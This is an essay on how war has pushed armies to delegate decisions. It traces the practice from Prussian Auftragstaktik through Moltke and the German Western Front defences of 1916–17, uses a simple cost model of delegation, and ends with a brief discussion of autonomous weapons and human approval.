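# How war has pushed commanders to delegate, and what that suggests about military AI

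## Why commanders delegate, and what they keep

Military delegation means giving a subordinate the right to make a decision that a superior could have kept. Every army delegates, since no general can direct each squad, but armies differ in how much they delegate and what they keep. The US and British armies now teach the doctrine of mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. It descends from Auftragstaktik, a Prussian and German practice. Armed forces face a similar choice with machines, because software can now find a target and guide a weapon onto it without human approval.

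### A panzer division waits for orders

In the first hour of 6 June 1944, General Edgar Feuchtinger, who commanded the German 21st Panzer Division near Caen, heard that parachutists were landing east of the city. His orders forbade him to move the division until he heard from Army Group B, the headquarters above him. According to Normandy War Guide's *Interrogation report by 1 Canadian Army, 1944 June*, he waited some six hours and heard nothing. At 0630 he sent his tanks, without orders, against the British 6th Airborne Division, which had dug in east of the river Orne. At about 1000 a corps headquarters told him to stop, turn round and cross to the west bank, where the defence of Caen was collapsing.

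The US Army's official history gives different times in its chapter *The Sixth of June*. In that account, Army Group B released the division at 0500 to attack the airborne troops, and the order to switch banks came at about noon. (A general under interrogation had reason to blame his superiors for the delay.) In both accounts, the division set off towards one enemy and lost hours turning towards another. It attacked at 1600. Part of one battalion reached the coast, and before dark Feuchtinger halted the line a few hundred yards from where it had started.

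Higher up, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, had a similar problem. Before 0400 he ordered one reserve panzer division towards Caen and told a second to get ready. Both belonged to the armed forces high command, and he asked its permission only after giving the orders. At about 0730 the high command replied that the divisions had to wait for Hitler's decision. Hitler released them at 1600. By then the cloud that might have hidden them had broken up, and Allied aircraft kept them off the roads until dark. Most of their strength did not reach the battle until 8 June.

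Freedom to act at one in the morning would have gained Feuchtinger hours, but he might have used them against the wrong enemy, so this case only partly supports letting the commander on the spot decide. When he did choose for himself, he moved against the paratroopers in front of him while, in the corps's judgement, a greater danger was growing across the river. Several senior German commanders, including Rundstedt, also thought that night that the landings were probably a diversion, and a reserve sent to the wrong stretch of coast is hard to get back.

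Feuchtinger decided to attack although his superiors had not delegated that decision to him. He had almost no latitude, meaning the range of choices he could make without asking. Controls are whatever limits or corrects a subordinate's choices, including selection, training, orders, boundaries between units, reporting, vetoes, punishment, and technical locks on weapons. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, against whom and with whose approval troops may use force, are a common form. The control on Feuchtinger was an order to wait, and the control on Rundstedt was a veto. The loosest control is commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, meant to guide subordinates when the plan fails. If Army Group B had told Feuchtinger in May that his main task was to keep any landing from reaching Caen, he would have had grounds to choose the west bank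 himself, provided he knew what was happening there.

Sources disagree about how much mission command leaves to the subordinate. US joint doctrine, as quoted by Hill and Niemi (2017) in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, describes it as "decentralized execution based upon mission-type orders". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* sets a stricter standard. It notes that even Russian commanders decentralise execution, and argues that the term is therefore meaningful only if the superior centralises nothing but the intent.

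### Pressures down and pressures up

Delay is the oldest reason to delegate. Each headquarters that passes a report upward delays it and alters it a little, as the US Marine Corps's 1996 doctrine explains in its chapter *Command and Control Theory*. The commander at the top also lacks an eyewitness's sense of how far to trust the information. If contact is lost, the subordinate can only follow old orders or use his own judgement. Some superiors prepare for that with predelegation, which gives subordinates authority in advance to use if stated conditions arise and they cannot reach their superior.

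Commanders can be short of time even when the radio works. Roman (1997), in *The Command or Control Dilemma*, reproduces a US general's table in which commanders had months to decide in the American Revolutionary War, weeks in the Civil War, days in the Second World War and hours in the Gulf War of 1991. The figures are rough, and Feuchtinger had less time than the table gives for his war, but the trend is plausible. Headquarters have not always worked that fast. In the Gulf War, the daily order for air attacks ran to 5,000 pages and took 72 hours to plan and carry out.

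Commanders also delegate because dispersed troops meet many different problems at once, and they have to wait if headquarters insists on solving them all. *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2017) applies to armies the general finding that uncertainty grows with an organisation's size and technical sophistication. Two remedies are to give each manager fewer subordinates and to push authority down. Conversely, Hill and Niemi note that when only a few operations are running, senior officers use the time they have to look into each one.

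The need to coordinate, by contrast, leads commanders to keep control. A Macedonian phalanx worked because nobody inside it improvised, and Hill and Niemi note that massed musketry later worked better under tight control for much the same reason. Shared resources have this effect in modern armies, since artillery that supports six battalions cannot take orders from all six. The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013) lists fire support, intelligence and logistics as strengths that tend to centralise an army.

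Distrust also leads superiors to keep decisions for themselves, for good reasons and bad. A superior may doubt a subordinate's competence or loyalty. Some rulers fear their officers enough to practise coup-proofing, which means organising an army so that it cannot overthrow them, and this usually makes it worse at fighting. In a democracy the distrust is milder. In *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, Lythgoe (2020) thinks many US Army commanders overcontrol because they lack trust in subordinates or dislike risk. He regards both as poor reasons because neither has anything to do with what the battle requires.

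Finally, leaders delegate less when an error could have serious political consequences. During the naval blockade in the Cuban missile crisis, a ship's captain could have started a nuclear war, and no president would leave that to him. Leaders can also intervene in much smaller decisions. President Johnson reportedly picked individual bombing targets in Vietnam. Recentralisation is the return of a delegated decision to a higher level, and it can happen during a war as easily as after one.

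### Van Creveld on uncertainty

In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld argued that an organisation with less information than its task requires has two options. It can increase its capacity to process information, or it can rearrange itself and the task to need less. He thought "no others are conceivable". Commanders try the first through detailed command and the second through mission command.

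He also argues that central control and delegation each move uncertainty to a different level of command without removing it. A headquarters that demands a full plan and constant reports knows where its units are and what they will do next, but its subordinates cannot tell whether they may act on what they see, or when an answer will come. Under delegation, the battalion commander knows what he may do, but the general must accept hours of not knowing what his battalions are doing. On 6 June the high command kept its reserves where it could find them, and two divisions sat still during bad flying weather, which was the best cover from Allied aircraft they would get.

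The bookseller Powell's carries a summary of van Creveld's book that describes the history of command as "an endless search for certainty." It reports his conclusion that armies have usually improved command by working around the limits of their technology, and less often by acquiring more of it. Hill and Niemi dispute this pessimism. They argue that technology may still lift the fog of war even though none has so far, and that a staff officer with good sensors may already understand a fight better than the people in it. Lythgoe answers that such attempts have mostly failed, and that headquarters with better communication links demand more information, which junior commanders must then spend their time supplying.

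Whether the superior knows more than the subordinate therefore has to be established in each case. In *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*, Samuels (2014) distinguishes eight styles of command by asking whether the superior knows more or less than the subordinate, whether the subordinate should use initiative, and whether the superior steps in when events go wrong. In mission command, the superior knows less, expects initiative and does not step in. In "restrictive control", the superior also knows less but behaves as if he knew more, issuing exact orders and intervening to enforce them. Samuels thinks armies can slip into restrictive control without noticing, because commanders who expect to be the best informed rarely notice when they are not.

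### A worked illustration

Economists have studied the same trade-off in firms. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a superior does better to delegate a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to consult the subordinate and then decide, as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. In his account, consultation loses information because people with different aims do not report candidly. Foerster and Habermacher describe avoiding that loss as the reason for delegating.

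A similar, simple example has old reports instead of slanted ones. Suppose a counterattack has one best aiming point, which shifts unpredictably along a line as the enemy moves. The penalty for aiming elsewhere is the square of the distance, so a miss of four kilometres is four times as bad as a miss of two. The superior knows only where the best point was when the last report left the front. If he decides, the expected penalty is V, the variance of the point's movement since then. The subordinate sees where the point is now but aims b kilometres to one side of it, perhaps because he worries more about his own flank or has misread what his superior wants. If he decides, the penalty is b². Delegating is better when b² is smaller than V.

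Let b be 3 kilometres and let V grow by 4 square kilometres an hour.

| Age of reports | Cost if the superior decides (V) | Cost if the subordinate decides (b = 3) | Same, after training (b = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 4 hours | 16 | 9 | 2.25 |

When reports are an hour old, the superior should keep the decision, because the expected loss is 4 if he keeps it and 9 if he delegates. When they are four hours old, he should delegate, because the loss from keeping it rises to 16 while the loss from delegating is still 9. If an engineer then lays a telephone line and reports arrive in fifteen minutes, he should take the decision back, even though nobody's character or doctrine has changed. The break-even delay is b² divided by 4, or 2.25 hours. Training that halves b cuts it to about 34 minutes, so an army that invests in its junior officers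 can benefit from delegation at shorter delays than an army that doesn't.

Delegation also brings a loss C from poor coordination, because the subordinate's neighbours do not know what he is about to do. If C is 4, the total loss from delegating is 13 and the break-even delay rises to 3.25 hours. If C is 8, the total is 17, and the superior should keep the decision even when his reports are four hours old. C need not be fixed, however. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a firm whose divisions must fit their decisions together. As coordination became more important, managers told each other more, but their reports to headquarters got worse because each exaggerated his own case to offset the compromise he expected. Decentralisation could be the better choice even where coordination mattered a great deal, provided the managers' incentives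 were sufficiently aligned. The military counterpart would be neighbouring units that can talk directly to one another.

The illustration favours the subordinate in two ways. First, it assumes he sees everything, whereas Feuchtinger could see paratroopers but not the collapse across the river. The comparison should therefore count the subordinate's own ignorance against him, along with b² and C. Second, it keeps b constant. Lythgoe argues that a shared understanding of the commander's intent has a short half-life in combat, because events change the situation for which the commander wrote it. Suppose contact breaks, and the trained subordinate's b starts at 1.5 kilometres and grows by half a kilometre every hour. Leaving C aside, trusting his judgement then beats holding him to his last orders only between the first hour and the ninth. After that, both are far off, but the old plan is the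 better guess.

Higher stakes alone do not change whether a commander should delegate. If every kilometre of error does ten times as much harm, the losses from delegating and from keeping control both grow tenfold, so the better choice stays the same. Political danger favours control when it increases b, as it does when a captain cannot know what a president is negotiating. It also favours control when a wrong action would do much more harm than a late one.

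Different controls reduce different parts of this sum. Selection, training and a clear intent shrink b, boundaries between units reduce C, and faster reporting shrinks V, which is why better communications often lead to recentralisation. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the superior worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A veto has a further drawback in battle because the superior judges the subordinate's choice using outdated information, so a good response to a changed situation will look wrong to him.

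### Two ways competition works

The claim that war pushes armies to delegate can refer to either of two processes. One is adaptation under pressure, in which a commander in trouble lets a subordinate decide, or the subordinate stops waiting for orders, as Feuchtinger did at 0630. This can happen within minutes, and a restored telephone line can reverse it just as quickly.

The other is imitation, in which armies study a winner and copy what they think made it win. The change spreads through manuals and staff colleges over years. Israel adopted German tactical doctrine in the 1950s, and the US Army explicitly modelled mission command on Auftragstaktik. Armies can misjudge why the winner succeeded. In Lythgoe's view, many American officers took from the Germans the freedom of junior leaders but overlooked the planning and rehearsal that made it work. Armies can also copy a doctrine without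 practising it. The Marine Corps Association's *Decentralized Decision Making*, for example, complains that colonels now make strike decisions that captains should make, and that referring these decisions up the chain wastes time. Imitation does not always favour delegation either. Maurice of Orange and Gustavus Adolphus often won decisively by bringing formations under tighter control, so an army that copied them would have learned to centralise.

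### When the subordinate is a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in current US policy. It excludes many weapons that rely on advanced software. For example, a drone with terminal guidance steers itself through the last part of its flight, but usually to a target that a human has chosen.

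Weapons differ in how much human involvement they require. Some need a human to approve each attack, while others attack unless a human stops them. When targets are few, the two arrangements may give the same results. But if a target appears every five seconds and the operator needs fifteen seconds to judge each one, the operator can judge only four of the twelve targets that appear in a minute. A weapon that needs approval won't attack the other eight, some of which may be incoming missiles, while a weapon that the operator can only stop will attack all eight without anyone having judged them. Similarly, if the radio link is jammed, the first weapon holds fire and the second attacks without human review. Other weapons involve humans even less. A person switches the weapon on, perhaps after setting an area, a duration and a type of target, and has no further part in what it attacks.

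Hill and Niemi predicted in 2017 that delegating to machines would move human decisions up the chain of command rather than give junior officers more to decide. Robots acting together at machine speed would leave a lieutenant no time to intervene usefully, so the decisions still open to humans would fall to whoever sets the system's task. The prediction rests on an analogy with musketry, but it distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse: how much a machine may do unasked, and which human gave it permission.

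We can compare cases as different as a Prussian captain and a missile battery by asking the same four questions about each. What pressure led the superior to delegate? What did the superior delegate, and to whom? Which controls stayed in place? What happened when the pressure eased, or when the delegation went wrong?

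## The Prussian army, 1806–1914

The Prussian army gave its officers more latitude over about a century, but the dates fit badly with a popular story that traces the change to a single defeat. In October 1806 Napoleon beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt, then occupied Berlin. *Auftragstaktik* (Kolář and Rak, 2018) gives the usual version of the story, in which the disaster shocked the army into reform, the reformers produced officers who could think for themselves, and Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke finished the work half a century later. If the story is right, Prussia is a very clear case of war forcing an army to delegate.

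### Jena and the reforms

At Jena, the French acted on their own initiative more than the Prussians did. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) quotes the historian Robert Citino's account. Marshal Ney pushed his corps into the line between two other marshals without orders and outran them both, which caused some tense moments until they fought their way up to him. Prussian infantry, meanwhile, halted within range of French skirmishers to form line as if on parade. Prussia fielded about 103,000 men in the campaign, and some 40 per cent of them were killed, wounded or captured.

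The next year King Frederick William III appointed a commission to explain the defeat. According to Kolář and Rak, it blamed poor leadership, too little training, bad recruitment, an officer corps that was too old, and an unsuitable organisation. Excessive control from above is not on the list, though poor leadership may include it. The remedies matched the findings. The king opened the officer corps to commoners, promotion came to depend on examinations, and a new war academy prepared officers for the General Staff, the body of trained planners that Gerhard von Scharnhorst and his fellow reformers created. These reforms changed the controls, above all selection and training, much more than they changed what an officer could decide in the field.

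The drill regulations of 1812 gave soldiers a little more latitude by introducing skirmishers, who fought in loose order ahead of the main line and mostly had to rely on their own judgement. But the 1847 edition was nearly twice as long and went back to prescribing movements mechanically. Sonnenberger thinks the army's role as protector of the crown, which became obvious in the revolution of 1848, held back its professional development until 1864. Field Marshal Friedrich von Wrangel, a veteran of the Napoleonic Wars, led the Prussian and Austrian forces against Denmark that year, 58 years after Jena. According to Kolář and Rak, he rejected Moltke's plan, preferred massed frontal attacks and told his subordinates little until he had to.

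The defeat at Jena therefore explains the schooling of Prussian officers better than the latitude they were given. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, David Stahel reports that the German historian Stephan Leistenschneider reached a similar conclusion, that Scharnhorst's reforms gave later officers a starting point but did not lead directly to Auftragstaktik.

### The order of 1858

On 16 December 1858 Prince William, who had just become regent for his ailing brother, issued a Cabinet Order against superiors who interfere too soon. Prussia was at peace and had fought no major war since 1815. William argued that such superiors stifled their subordinates' "desire, love and joy of service", made it impossible to train anyone in independence, and failed to grow into their own rank because they kept doing their previous job. He made it his generals' duty to oppose the habit, and the army later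 called his order the "Magna Charta of Independence".

The passage that Stahel quotes mentions no enemy and no new weapon. Two of its three reasons concern preparation for war, so William may well have had a future campaign in mind, but nobody was forcing him to act. In the terms of the earlier illustration, he was working in peacetime to reduce b, the gap between what a subordinate aims at and what his superior wants. Peacetime suits this work because a captain's bad decision on manoeuvres wastes only an afternoon.

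Albrecht von Roon, the military scholar reorganising the army for William, wanted to loosen its training. Prince Friedrich Karl, one of Roon's former pupils, commanded III Corps and applied the order enthusiastically. In an essay on the Prussian officer, he described a general rebuking a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order. The general told the officer that the king had given him his rank so that he would know when to disobey. Friedrich Karl believed that no other army allowed such independence, but he was praising officers he had trained himself. Stahel also points out that the change looked radical largely because the old system had been so rigid.

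Moltke, who became chief of the General Staff in 1857, also pushed for delegation. In The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, the historian Jörg Muth writes that Moltke was appalled by the amount of paper and the detail of the orders at the staff's 1858 war games. Moltke's rule was that an order should contain only what the subordinate could not work out for himself.

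### Faster rifles and larger armies

Two pressures then made it harder for commanders to deny their subordinates latitude. The first was the breech-loading rifle, which loads from the rear and fires much faster than a muzzle-loader. Close columns were too easy a target for it, so infantry spread out, and officers could no longer direct all their men by voice. Sonnenberger's 2013 thesis, *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, gives the Prussian spacing. A platoon of 25 skirmishers stood five or six paces apart in a line up to 150 paces long, with the rest of the company 150 paces behind. The private soldier gained only a little freedom. He chose his cover and when to fire, kept his leader in sight, and carried on if the leader fell.

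Prussia had the advantage in rifles in 1866, but by 1870 the French had a breech-loader with a longer range. After the war with France, the 1876 regulations required every leader of skirmishers to watch the enemy and the ground and to judge whether he could get round a flank. Officers also had to explain the purpose of a movement, where a command alone had once been enough. So war did give small units more latitude, but this came 18 years after William's order.

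The second pressure was size. In 1870 Prussia and its German allies sent 384,000 men towards France in three armies, far more than one man could direct. Moltke had already written in his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869 that the higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding the detail it needed. He wrote that an officer would often find himself without orders and that it would be absurd to wait for them, but that, as a rule, the officer did most good by carrying out his superior's will. In *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, Moltke called it a "delusion" to think that anyone can plan a campaign far ahead and follow it exactly, because the first clash changes what is possible.

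The General Staff taught independence by publishing examples, including some failures. On 2 February 1864, Prince Friedrich Karl's corps reached its objective in Schleswig by nine in the morning. He then attacked the fortified river crossing at Missunde on his own initiative and was beaten off with nearly 200 casualties. Moltke had already concluded in three essays that a crossing there would be very difficult. The General Staff still praised the prince's "enterprising spirit" in its published study.

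The Prussian staff drew a lesson from the conduct of two generals at Königgrätz, where Prussia defeated Austria on 3 July 1866. General Albert von Bonin received a letter in the night that allowed him to advance before his superior's orders arrived, but he waited for the orders. His leading troops set off at 0930 and reached the fighting at about 1630. General Constantin von Alvensleben of the Guards marched without waiting and arrived in time to help Prussian units that were close to defeat around noon. According to Sonnenberger's thesis, a neighbouring division had asked Alvensleben for help, and his own commander had just told him to take up a defensive position and go no further. The king gave him Prussia's highest decoration for bravery, and the staff held him up as a model of marching to the sound of the guns, although his action was closer to disobedience than the official lesson suggested.

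### Steinmetz in August 1870

General Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz, who was in his seventies and had done well in 1866, commanded the First Army against France. It was the smallest of the three armies, with about 50,000 men near the frontier in early August, and Moltke gave it a supporting role. Friedrich Karl's Second Army, 194,000 strong, was to come out of the forests of the Palatinate and face the French. Steinmetz was to wait to the north, near Tholey, ready to strike the French flank.

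Steinmetz spread his troops southwards onto the Second Army's roads. When headquarters told him to clear them, he marched his whole army towards the river Saar. According to Moltke's history, he did so because the villages to the north were full and another corps was arriving. According to WEHD's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz*, he had resented wealth and rank all his life and took the order as an attempt to push him, a humbler soldier, out of the fighting to make room for a prince.

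On 6 August columns from both armies ran into each other at Saarbrücken. General von Kameke, who commanded one of Steinmetz's divisions, saw French troops on the heights of Spicheren, took them for a rearguard and attacked with the one brigade at hand. The French had a whole corps there, in a strong position. Neighbouring commanders hurried towards the gunfire, two of them before receiving orders, and saved the attack. Their arrival also put three generals in command one after another, and battalions became so mixed that they were extremely difficult to control. The Prussians won, with 4,871 casualties against 4,078 French.

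According to Sonnenberger, Steinmetz disrupted the plan by blocking the Second Army's routes, separating its main body from its leading troops and spoiling the chance of encircling the French just inside their border. In his history, Moltke plays this down, on the ground that a tactical victory "rarely fails to fit in with a strategic design". His verdict deserves some suspicion, because his nephew recalls in the preface that Moltke believed patriotism forbade a writer to damage the prestige of the army's great names. Moltke had also criticised these battles soon after the war, but the General Staff left that criticism out of its published study.

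Moltke first responded by taking decisions back. Only royal headquarters could now assign or change each army's roads. On 11 August he moved headquarters up between the First and Second Armies and began sending specific orders for each corps, a task he normally left to the army commanders. The Third Army, which had the southern flank to itself, kept its freedom. The earlier illustration predicts this pattern. V was small because headquarters was close to the front and had fresh information, and C, the harm from poor coordination, was large because two armies were sharing roads.

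Steinmetz now became cautious, and tried to protect his independence by concealing where his headquarters was. But on 14 August one of his brigade commanders saw the French withdrawing towards Metz and attacked. Neighbouring units joined in, and they lost 5,000 men in a battle nobody had planned. Four days later, at Gravelotte, Steinmetz sent his troops into a frontal attack before the decisive move against the French flank had begun. In WEHD's words, he "lost his temper and wasted his troops". According to Larousse's *Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz*, Moltke dismissed him for insubordination. He went home as governor-general of two corps districts and retired in April 1871. For the pursuit after Gravelotte, Moltke gave the armies back their broad freedom.

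Steinmetz kept his command after wrecking the opening plan and lost it only after a second, bloodier failure. General von Kirchbach also defied his superior, at Wörth on 6 August. The Crown Prince had forbidden anyone to start a battle that day, but Kirchbach's corps was already so deeply engaged that he thought it more dangerous to stop, and he continued on his own responsibility. A Bavarian corps obeyed the order and pulled back, leaving his flank unsupported. The Germans won with nearly 10,500 casualties, but their cavalry had stayed in its quarters because nobody expected a battle, so there was no immediate pursuit. Kirchbach departed from his order because events had overtaken it, a justification Steinmetz lacked on 4 August, when the reasons for keeping him at Tholey still held.

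### The case for standard forms

After the war, Generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski argued for binding standard forms of attack, and they and their allies became known as the "normal-tacticians". Stahel takes their concern seriously. An attack on modern rifles worked only if many companies concentrated their fire on the same place and then advanced together. Ten captains might each respond well to the ground in front of them and still fail to produce a coordinated attack. One adherent argued that even excellent generals with ideally trained junior commanders would achieve little if the troops had not practised fixed formations and regulated fire. The whole army had to learn these in the same way during peacetime.

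They thought C was large and that common forms were the best way to reduce it. The tangle of battalions at Spicheren supports this view. There was also little alternative, because two companies under fire several hundred paces apart in 1880 could hardly discuss their plans. They also feared that officers would treat independence as permission to do as they liked, as Steinmetz had done when he commanded an army.

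Their weakness was that rifles kept improving. Dense lines still had some chance on a battlefield covered in black-powder smoke. *Infantry Doctrine* describes how magazine rifles and smokeless powder, which the German army adopted with its 1888 rifle, made such lines disastrous. The leading reformers Sigismund von Schlichting and Wilhelm von Blume conceded part of the argument. They warned against turning independence into an absolute law and accepted that a commander sometimes had to restrict it.

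### The regulations of 1888 and 1906

The 1888 infantry regulations favored the reformers. They separated battle training from parade drill for the first time. A battalion commander was to give each company a mission and let its captain choose the method, intervening only when an obvious mistake threatened to take the battle in the wrong direction. In the foreword, Emperor William II threatened to retire any officer who restricted the latitude that the regulations deliberately allowed. This was an unusual form of control because it targeted superiors who interfered. He also wanted superiors to punish breaches of the drill rules but to correct misunderstandings about battle by teaching.

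An article from about 1891, carried by the Dutch military society KVBK, reports that German critics had long been attacking the new regulations, then only three years old, and that the dispute over standard forms had reopened. The word *Auftragstaktik* comes from this dispute. In *Wissen und Krieg*, Stachelbeck (2026) traces its first appearance in print to an 1892 article by Boguslawski and notes that mainly opponents used it at first.

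Stahel credits two foreign wars with the final victory of Auftragstaktik in the theoretical debate. German officers studied the Boer War of 1899–1902, which gave them the phrase "emptiness of the battlefield" for attacks on an enemy hidden by the ground, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, where dispersed infantry again depended on junior leaders. This was closer to the slow kind of learning, through study and imitation, than to adaptation by an army in trouble.

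The 1906 regulations required a subordinate to change an order or leave it undone if his superior could not have known the situation or if events had overtaken the order. He then had to report this, and he bore full responsibility. Failure to act was a graver fault than a mistaken choice of means. But the same passage warned officers against arbitrary decisions and against letting a know-it-all manner replace obedience. The General Staff's commentary was also warier of initiative than its older studies had been, and no longer treated it as good in itself. Drill also survived. *Das neue Exerzierreglement für die Infanterie*, an article in the magazine *Die Grenzboten*, assured readers that the army had not the slightest thought of giving up strict Prussian drill.

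### How old was the tradition?

Historians disagree about how far back delegation goes in the Prussian army. Citino describes an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to the Second World War. Muth also starts in the seventeenth century. He says that Frederick the Great ordered delegation on the battlefield and that Moltke put it into words, but accepts that officers then argued about it for thirty years. Leistenschneider, who studied regulations and military journals up to 1914, concludes that the doctrine came late, was bitterly disputed and did not grow naturally out of Prussian habits. Marco Sigg compared the doctrine with what commanders did between 1869 and 1945. He found that practice varied with the circumstances and the level of command, and that in the Second World War delegation was rarer among junior leaders than among generals, who often abused it.

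Citino and Leistenschneider are partly describing different things. Prussia had aggressive generals who acted without orders long before it had a rule about when they should. Citino's long tradition describes such men well, but not the regulations of 1847 or Wrangel's way of command. Leistenschneider has the better evidence on when the army as a whole adopted the practice. Adoption was uneven even after 1858. Some commanders suppressed initiative, while others wanted more of it than their subordinates showed. On the eve of Gravelotte, General August von Goeben complained that people kept saying "no step without an order" while he kept telling his generals to act independently. Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age in which the whole German army thought and acted as Auftragstaktik required.

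### What kept independence within bounds

Moltke could tolerate so much independence because his officers had learned to think about war in similar ways. They solved tactical problems on paper, played war games and debated cases that forced a decision. According to Muth's article in The Strategy Bridge, this training weeded out the slow and the indecisive. Moltke visited the military schools, sat in on lessons and corrected the teachers. The army also tried to end the hazing of cadets, since boys who had learned only to submit would struggle to act independently as officers. Graduates of the same academy served as staff officers in the higher headquarters, so a general and a distant subordinate could often guess what the other would do.

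Officers still had to obey the purpose of an order, but they could depart from its wording and had to report what they had done. This was a weak check on ambitious officers, who most needed one, because an ambitious officer can usually persuade himself that his own plan serves the purpose. Sonnenberger thinks the General Staff's praise of initiative helped to produce generals who would not accept a supporting role, and that the elder Moltke's strong leadership made up for this. If schooling failed, the army could remove a commander, but that power works only if a superior knows what is happening and is willing to use it.

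In August 1914 General Hermann von François, who commanded a corps in East Prussia, ignored his orders and attacked the Russians at the border. His army headquarters found out when his artillery asked for more ammunition. Nothing happened to him, but a few days later the high command dismissed his superior, General Maximilian von Prittwitz, for losing his nerve and ordering a general retreat. François later delayed an attack that the new command wanted, and it had to press him twice. In the west, Moltke's nephew, now chief of staff, had seven armies to coordinate. He kept his headquarters in Luxembourg, far behind the advance, and on 1 and 2 September he received no reports from the First or the Second Army.

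## The German army on the Western Front, 1914–1918

During the first weeks of the war, the younger Moltke's headquarters alternated between trying to control its armies and leaving them to themselves. He lost his post in September 1914. His successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, knew that other generals wanted him gone too. Boff (2018) writes in *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, an article on the US military news site Task & Purpose, that Falkenhayn responded by limiting what he gave his subordinates and by sending men he trusted to run sensitive operations outside the normal chain of command. By then the front had settled into trenches, and over the next four years the army let its front-line battalions make more decisions, while the high command took decisions back from the generals between it and the battalions.

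### The Somme

When the British and French attacked on the Somme in July 1916, General Fritz von Below commanded the main German army there. He told his troops to hold the front line to the death and to counterattack wherever they lost ground. The high command dismissed some commanders who failed to retake a trench, so others crowded men into the front line, where Allied guns could most easily reach them. The British alone fired more than 1.6 million shells in their opening bombardment and assault.

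Germany lost about 750,000 men at Verdun and the Somme in 1916. In *Context*, a chapter of his book on German command, Cowan (2023) cites a corps commander who thought none of the six divisions that had passed through his corps could attack successfully. In his view, good junior officers could have made up for weaker soldiers, but the army was running out of good officers too.

Some units had already found a partial remedy by leaving their trenches, which aircraft easily spotted, and fighting from shell holes. *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917* (Cowan, 2019) reports that most units liked the change because it saved lives and restored their initiative. Others complained that it made artillery support, control and coordination with neighbouring units harder. The difficulty of coordinating with neighbours corresponds to C in the earlier illustration.

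Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff replaced Falkenhayn in late August, and Ludendorff in practice ran the army. He toured the front and asked for candid reports. On 1 December 1916 the high command issued a manual, *The Principles of Command in the Defensive Battle in Position Warfare*. Two officers on its staff, Max Bauer and Hermann Geyer, had drafted it with help from a divisional commander who had just come from the Somme. Cowan believes the manual codified what units were already doing.

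### Defence in depth

*The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981) describes the layout the army adopted. A thinly held outpost zone, 500 to 1,000 metres deep, faced the enemy. Behind it, the main trenches formed the front edge of a battle zone about 1,500 to 3,000 metres deep, where the defenders expected the decisive fighting. Heavy guns and reserves stood further back. A regiment held about a kilometre of front with its three battalions one behind another. Where the high command expected a major attack, it often placed a second division behind the first.

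When a bombardment began, the forward German troops left their trenches and moved sideways, forwards or back among the shell holes to escape it. The attacking infantry then met fire from the survivors and from machine guns on slopes that Allied observers could not see. As the attackers advanced, they outran their own artillery, which followed a timetable they could not change. German guns shelled the ground behind them to cut them off from help. The nearest German reserves then counterattacked before the attackers could dig in. If that failed, the Germans spent several days preparing a second, deliberate counterattack.

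The first counterattack had to come quickly, because the Germans had found that late ones usually failed. Asking permission took time, and shellfire could cut unburied telephone lines. The army therefore gave the commander of the front battalion complete control of his sector, so he could counterattack without waiting for permission. If the reserve battalion entered his sector, he commanded it too, even if its own commander outranked him, because he knew the ground and had seen the morning's fighting. The regimental commander, nominally his superior, spent the battle sending up ammunition and getting the reserve battalion ready. Eventually battalion commanders could bypass him and report directly to the division.

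The same rule applied one level up, where the general whose division held the line took command of any counterattack troops that entered his sector, "regardless of any questions of seniority", in the words of the September 1917 edition. He also got control of most of the artillery, which corps headquarters had often kept. Corps had become less suited to running a battle because divisions on the Somme wore out in about two weeks and had to be replaced. Corps headquarters stayed in place and managed the fixed defences and supplies as divisions came and went.

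A battalion commander still could not abandon his position for good. Troops who gave ground during a battle had to retake it by the end. Under the December 1916 manual, the division decided whether to withdraw permanently, though a brigade or regiment could decide in urgent cases. In March 1917 the high command moved that decision up to corps or army and let divisions make it only in the most urgent cases. The table shows how authority moved both up and down the chain of command within a few months.

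| Decision | Who held it in 1917 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Launching an immediate counterattack | Commanders on the spot | Down |
| Commanding reinforcements in a battalion's sector | Front battalion commander | Down, past the regiment |
| Controlling most of the artillery | Division | Down, from corps |
| Abandoning a position permanently | Corps or army | Up, from division |
| Setting defensive methods | High command, in a binding manual from June | Up |

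### Objections and first tests

Below and his chief of staff, Colonel Fritz von Lossberg, disliked letting forward troops fall back. Lossberg feared that so many small units moving at once would cause chaos, and other officers doubted that hastily trained men could manage it. In January 1917 the high command circulated a report from Below's army that repeated the order to resist to the death, and in February new infantry regulations required squads to hold out to the last man. Lupfer admires Ludendorff for publishing his critics, while Cowan thinks this probably caused confusion. Geyer later wrote that Below's army had seriously hindered the war effort by insisting on rigid defence. Geyer was defending his own manual, but two contradictory sets of official instructions were little help to a division with only a few weeks to train.

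On 9 April 1917 British and Canadian troops attacked at Arras and broke through all the prepared positions in part of the line. Cowan, in *Holding Out*, describes something like panic among the German commanders. The local army had kept its reserves too far back to counterattack in time. Ludendorff sent Lossberg to take over as its chief of staff. Lossberg moved the reserves closer and, despite his earlier objections, let troops give ground where the terrain favoured it. When British battalions attacked one sector at 0530 on 14 April, German artillery and unexpected small-arms fire broke them up. By 0800 the survivors were back where they had started, and the leading units had lost two-thirds of their strength.

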